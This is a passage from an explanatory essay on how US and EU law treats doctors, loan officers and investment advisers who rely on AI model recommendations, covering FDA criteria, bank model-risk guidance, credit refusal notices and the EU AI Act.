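| Plain description of the method, the data behind it and its validation | Judge how reliable it is for patients like this one |
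| Facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | Look for a reason why this recommendation might be wrong |

This list is close to what clinicians ask for in interviews. Most research on explanations has tested displays such as bar charts and saliency maps, which would supply only a small part of the list.

### Do current explanations meet the test?

A SHAP chart alone probably would not satisfy the FDA's recommendations. It helps to show how the software treated one patient's data, but that is only one of the items the FDA recommends providing. A written rationale may be even less suitable, since it can justify the software's recommendation without showing how the software reached it.

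Software that matches a patient to a published guideline fits the test much better. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure, identifies the guideline behind the list, shows how the patient meets its criteria and indicates whether expected information is missing from the record. A doctor who knows the guideline could work through the same steps and reach a different conclusion. Nobody could do this with a model that combines hundreds of variables in ways its developers can't describe in words.

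Developers of such models can still supply everything in the table. The FDA wants background information however complex or proprietary the software is, and it names AI techniques as one possible method. So a complex model might formally qualify even if a doctor could not reconstruct its reasoning. It is debatable whether the doctor would then be independently reviewing the basis for the recommendation, because they would have evidence about the model and the patient but could not see how the model used the patient's data to reach its recommendation.

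The law also focuses on what the software is intended to do, which is easier to establish than what happens when doctors use it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it does not generally ask for proof that doctors reject wrong recommendations. A stricter test would give two groups of doctors the same right and wrong recommendations, show only one group the software's supporting information, and check whether that group accepted clearly fewer of the wrong ones. Few of today's explanations would be likely to pass, since experiments have found little evidence that explanations help doctors reject wrong recommendations.

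Software that fails the review test can still reach patients, but the FDA regulates it as a device and may review it before it goes on sale. American law therefore lets doctors use a model whose reasoning they can't check, provided the model is regulated. This resembles London's view that good evidence of reliability can stand in for an explanation. The arrangement is weakest for exempt software, because the doctor's own review has to replace the regulator's.

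The rules may change again, since the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because flaws in opaque systems are hard for hospitals to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's actual risk, as Bettelheim reports.

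### Effective challenge in banks

Bank regulators put most of the job of questioning a model on people other than the loan officer. The guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies issued on 17 April 2026 defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life, from development to monitoring. These experts need the knowledge to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

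A loan officer usually lacks at least the last of these. An officer may suspect that the model underestimates the risk of restaurants, but has seen only a few of them and can override only one recommendation at a time. A validator with the bank's full records can check whether restaurants default 1.5 times as often as predicted, and have the model corrected for every officer. If officers often overrode the model for one type of borrower, the validator could use those overrides to decide where to look. The agencies encourage such feedback from a model's users.

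The agencies also accept that a bank may not be able to understand a model fully. When validators can't usefully examine the theory behind a model, they may instead measure how interpretable it is or compare it with other models. Banks often can't see a vendor's code or data, but the agencies still expect them to learn how the product was designed and to monitor its results. Even a well-validated model can be wrong, so people who use its output benefit from knowing its limits and considering other information as well.

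The guidance isn't enforceable, but regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies also withdrew older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The most important omission from the revised interagency guidance is generative AI. The agencies excluded it and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers a conventional model that predicts default, but not a language model that writes the officer a persuasive explanation of the prediction. A bank's general risk controls should still apply to the language model. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance reg alert* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information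 about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must give applicants reasons for refusing them credit, but those reasons are not designed to help a loan officer judge a model. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. Small businesses have similar rights, while the rules for larger ones are looser.

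The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the official commentary on Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of employment" can be enough.

If the lender refuses the applicant who spent a gap in employment earning a professional certificate, its notice could accurately and lawfully give employment history as the main reason, even though this applicant would have repaid the loan. The notice explains the refusal to the applicant after the decision. The officer still has to decide whether to refuse, and needs to know that the model penalised the gap and had no information about the certificate.

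Lenders also have some choice about which reasons count as the main ones. Suppose a scoring system awards points for payment record and trading history, and an applicant needs 45 points to pass.

| | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Trading history | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 55 | 45 |

Compared with all applicants, this applicant loses 20 points on payment record and 5 on trading history, so payment record is the main reason. Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant loses 5 on payment record and 10 on trading history, so trading history is the main reason. The commentary accepts either comparison. Both answers are true, but an officer would check different things depending on which one they received, and neither affects the chance that the applicant will repay.

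The reasons a lender must give for a refusal can still reveal an error, such as late payments that belong to someone else, but the applicant sees those reasons only after being refused. A lender could catch some of these errors by having the loan officer discuss the draft reasons with the applicant before deciding.

The duty also applies when an officer overrides the model. If the model recommends approval but the officer refuses the application because of something the applicant said, the notice should give the officer's reason. An officer who can't explain the objection to the applicant in writing has some cause to reconsider it.

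### Duties to investment clients

Investment advisers in the United States owe their clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates them, said in 2019 that an adviser must act in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The adviser must also investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information.

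A model's recommendation to buy a share might help with an adviser's investigation, but it doesn't show whether a retired client can afford to lose the money, so an adviser can follow an accurate model and still give bad advice. The duty to investigate doesn't necessarily require the adviser to know why the model recommended a share, but an adviser who knows nothing about the model's testing, data or past errors would struggle to show that relying on it was reasonable.

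Unlike a lender, an adviser also puts the client's money at risk. Because a banker's involvement made customers of the German savings bank more willing to follow advice, a firm that puts an adviser's name on a model's recommendation should make sure the adviser has actually reviewed it for that client.

### Oversight and explanation in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer than American law to regulating how experts rely on AI. Its heaviest requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, which would cover many surgical overlays. The credit category does not cover loans to companies, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include choosing investments.

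Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

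These conditions are sensible, and some are easy to meet. The surgeons in the Toronto trial, for example, can have the overlay turned off at any time. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because planted errors misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had trained in evaluating an AI's answers. Most users could still accept a system's mistakes even if they were well trained and had a stop button. The Act requires oversight to be effective, and checking that would require measuring how often the overseers catch errors.

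Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused borrower could therefore ask how the lender used the score, which goes further than the list of reasons American lenders must give. But the right covers only the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes personal credit but not systems that are high-risk because they are part of a medical device. A patient would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on informed consent, to learn what an overlay contributed to an operation.

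The original text applied these duties to credit scoring from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

Hashimoto and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decisions with significant legal or personal consequences. These are decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A loan decision may therefore fall under the restriction even if a loan officer formally makes it.

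This makes an officer's reliance on the score a legal question, which the agreement rate alone can't settle. Records of what the officers checked, and of cases where new information changed their decisions, would be much better evidence that a person had decided.
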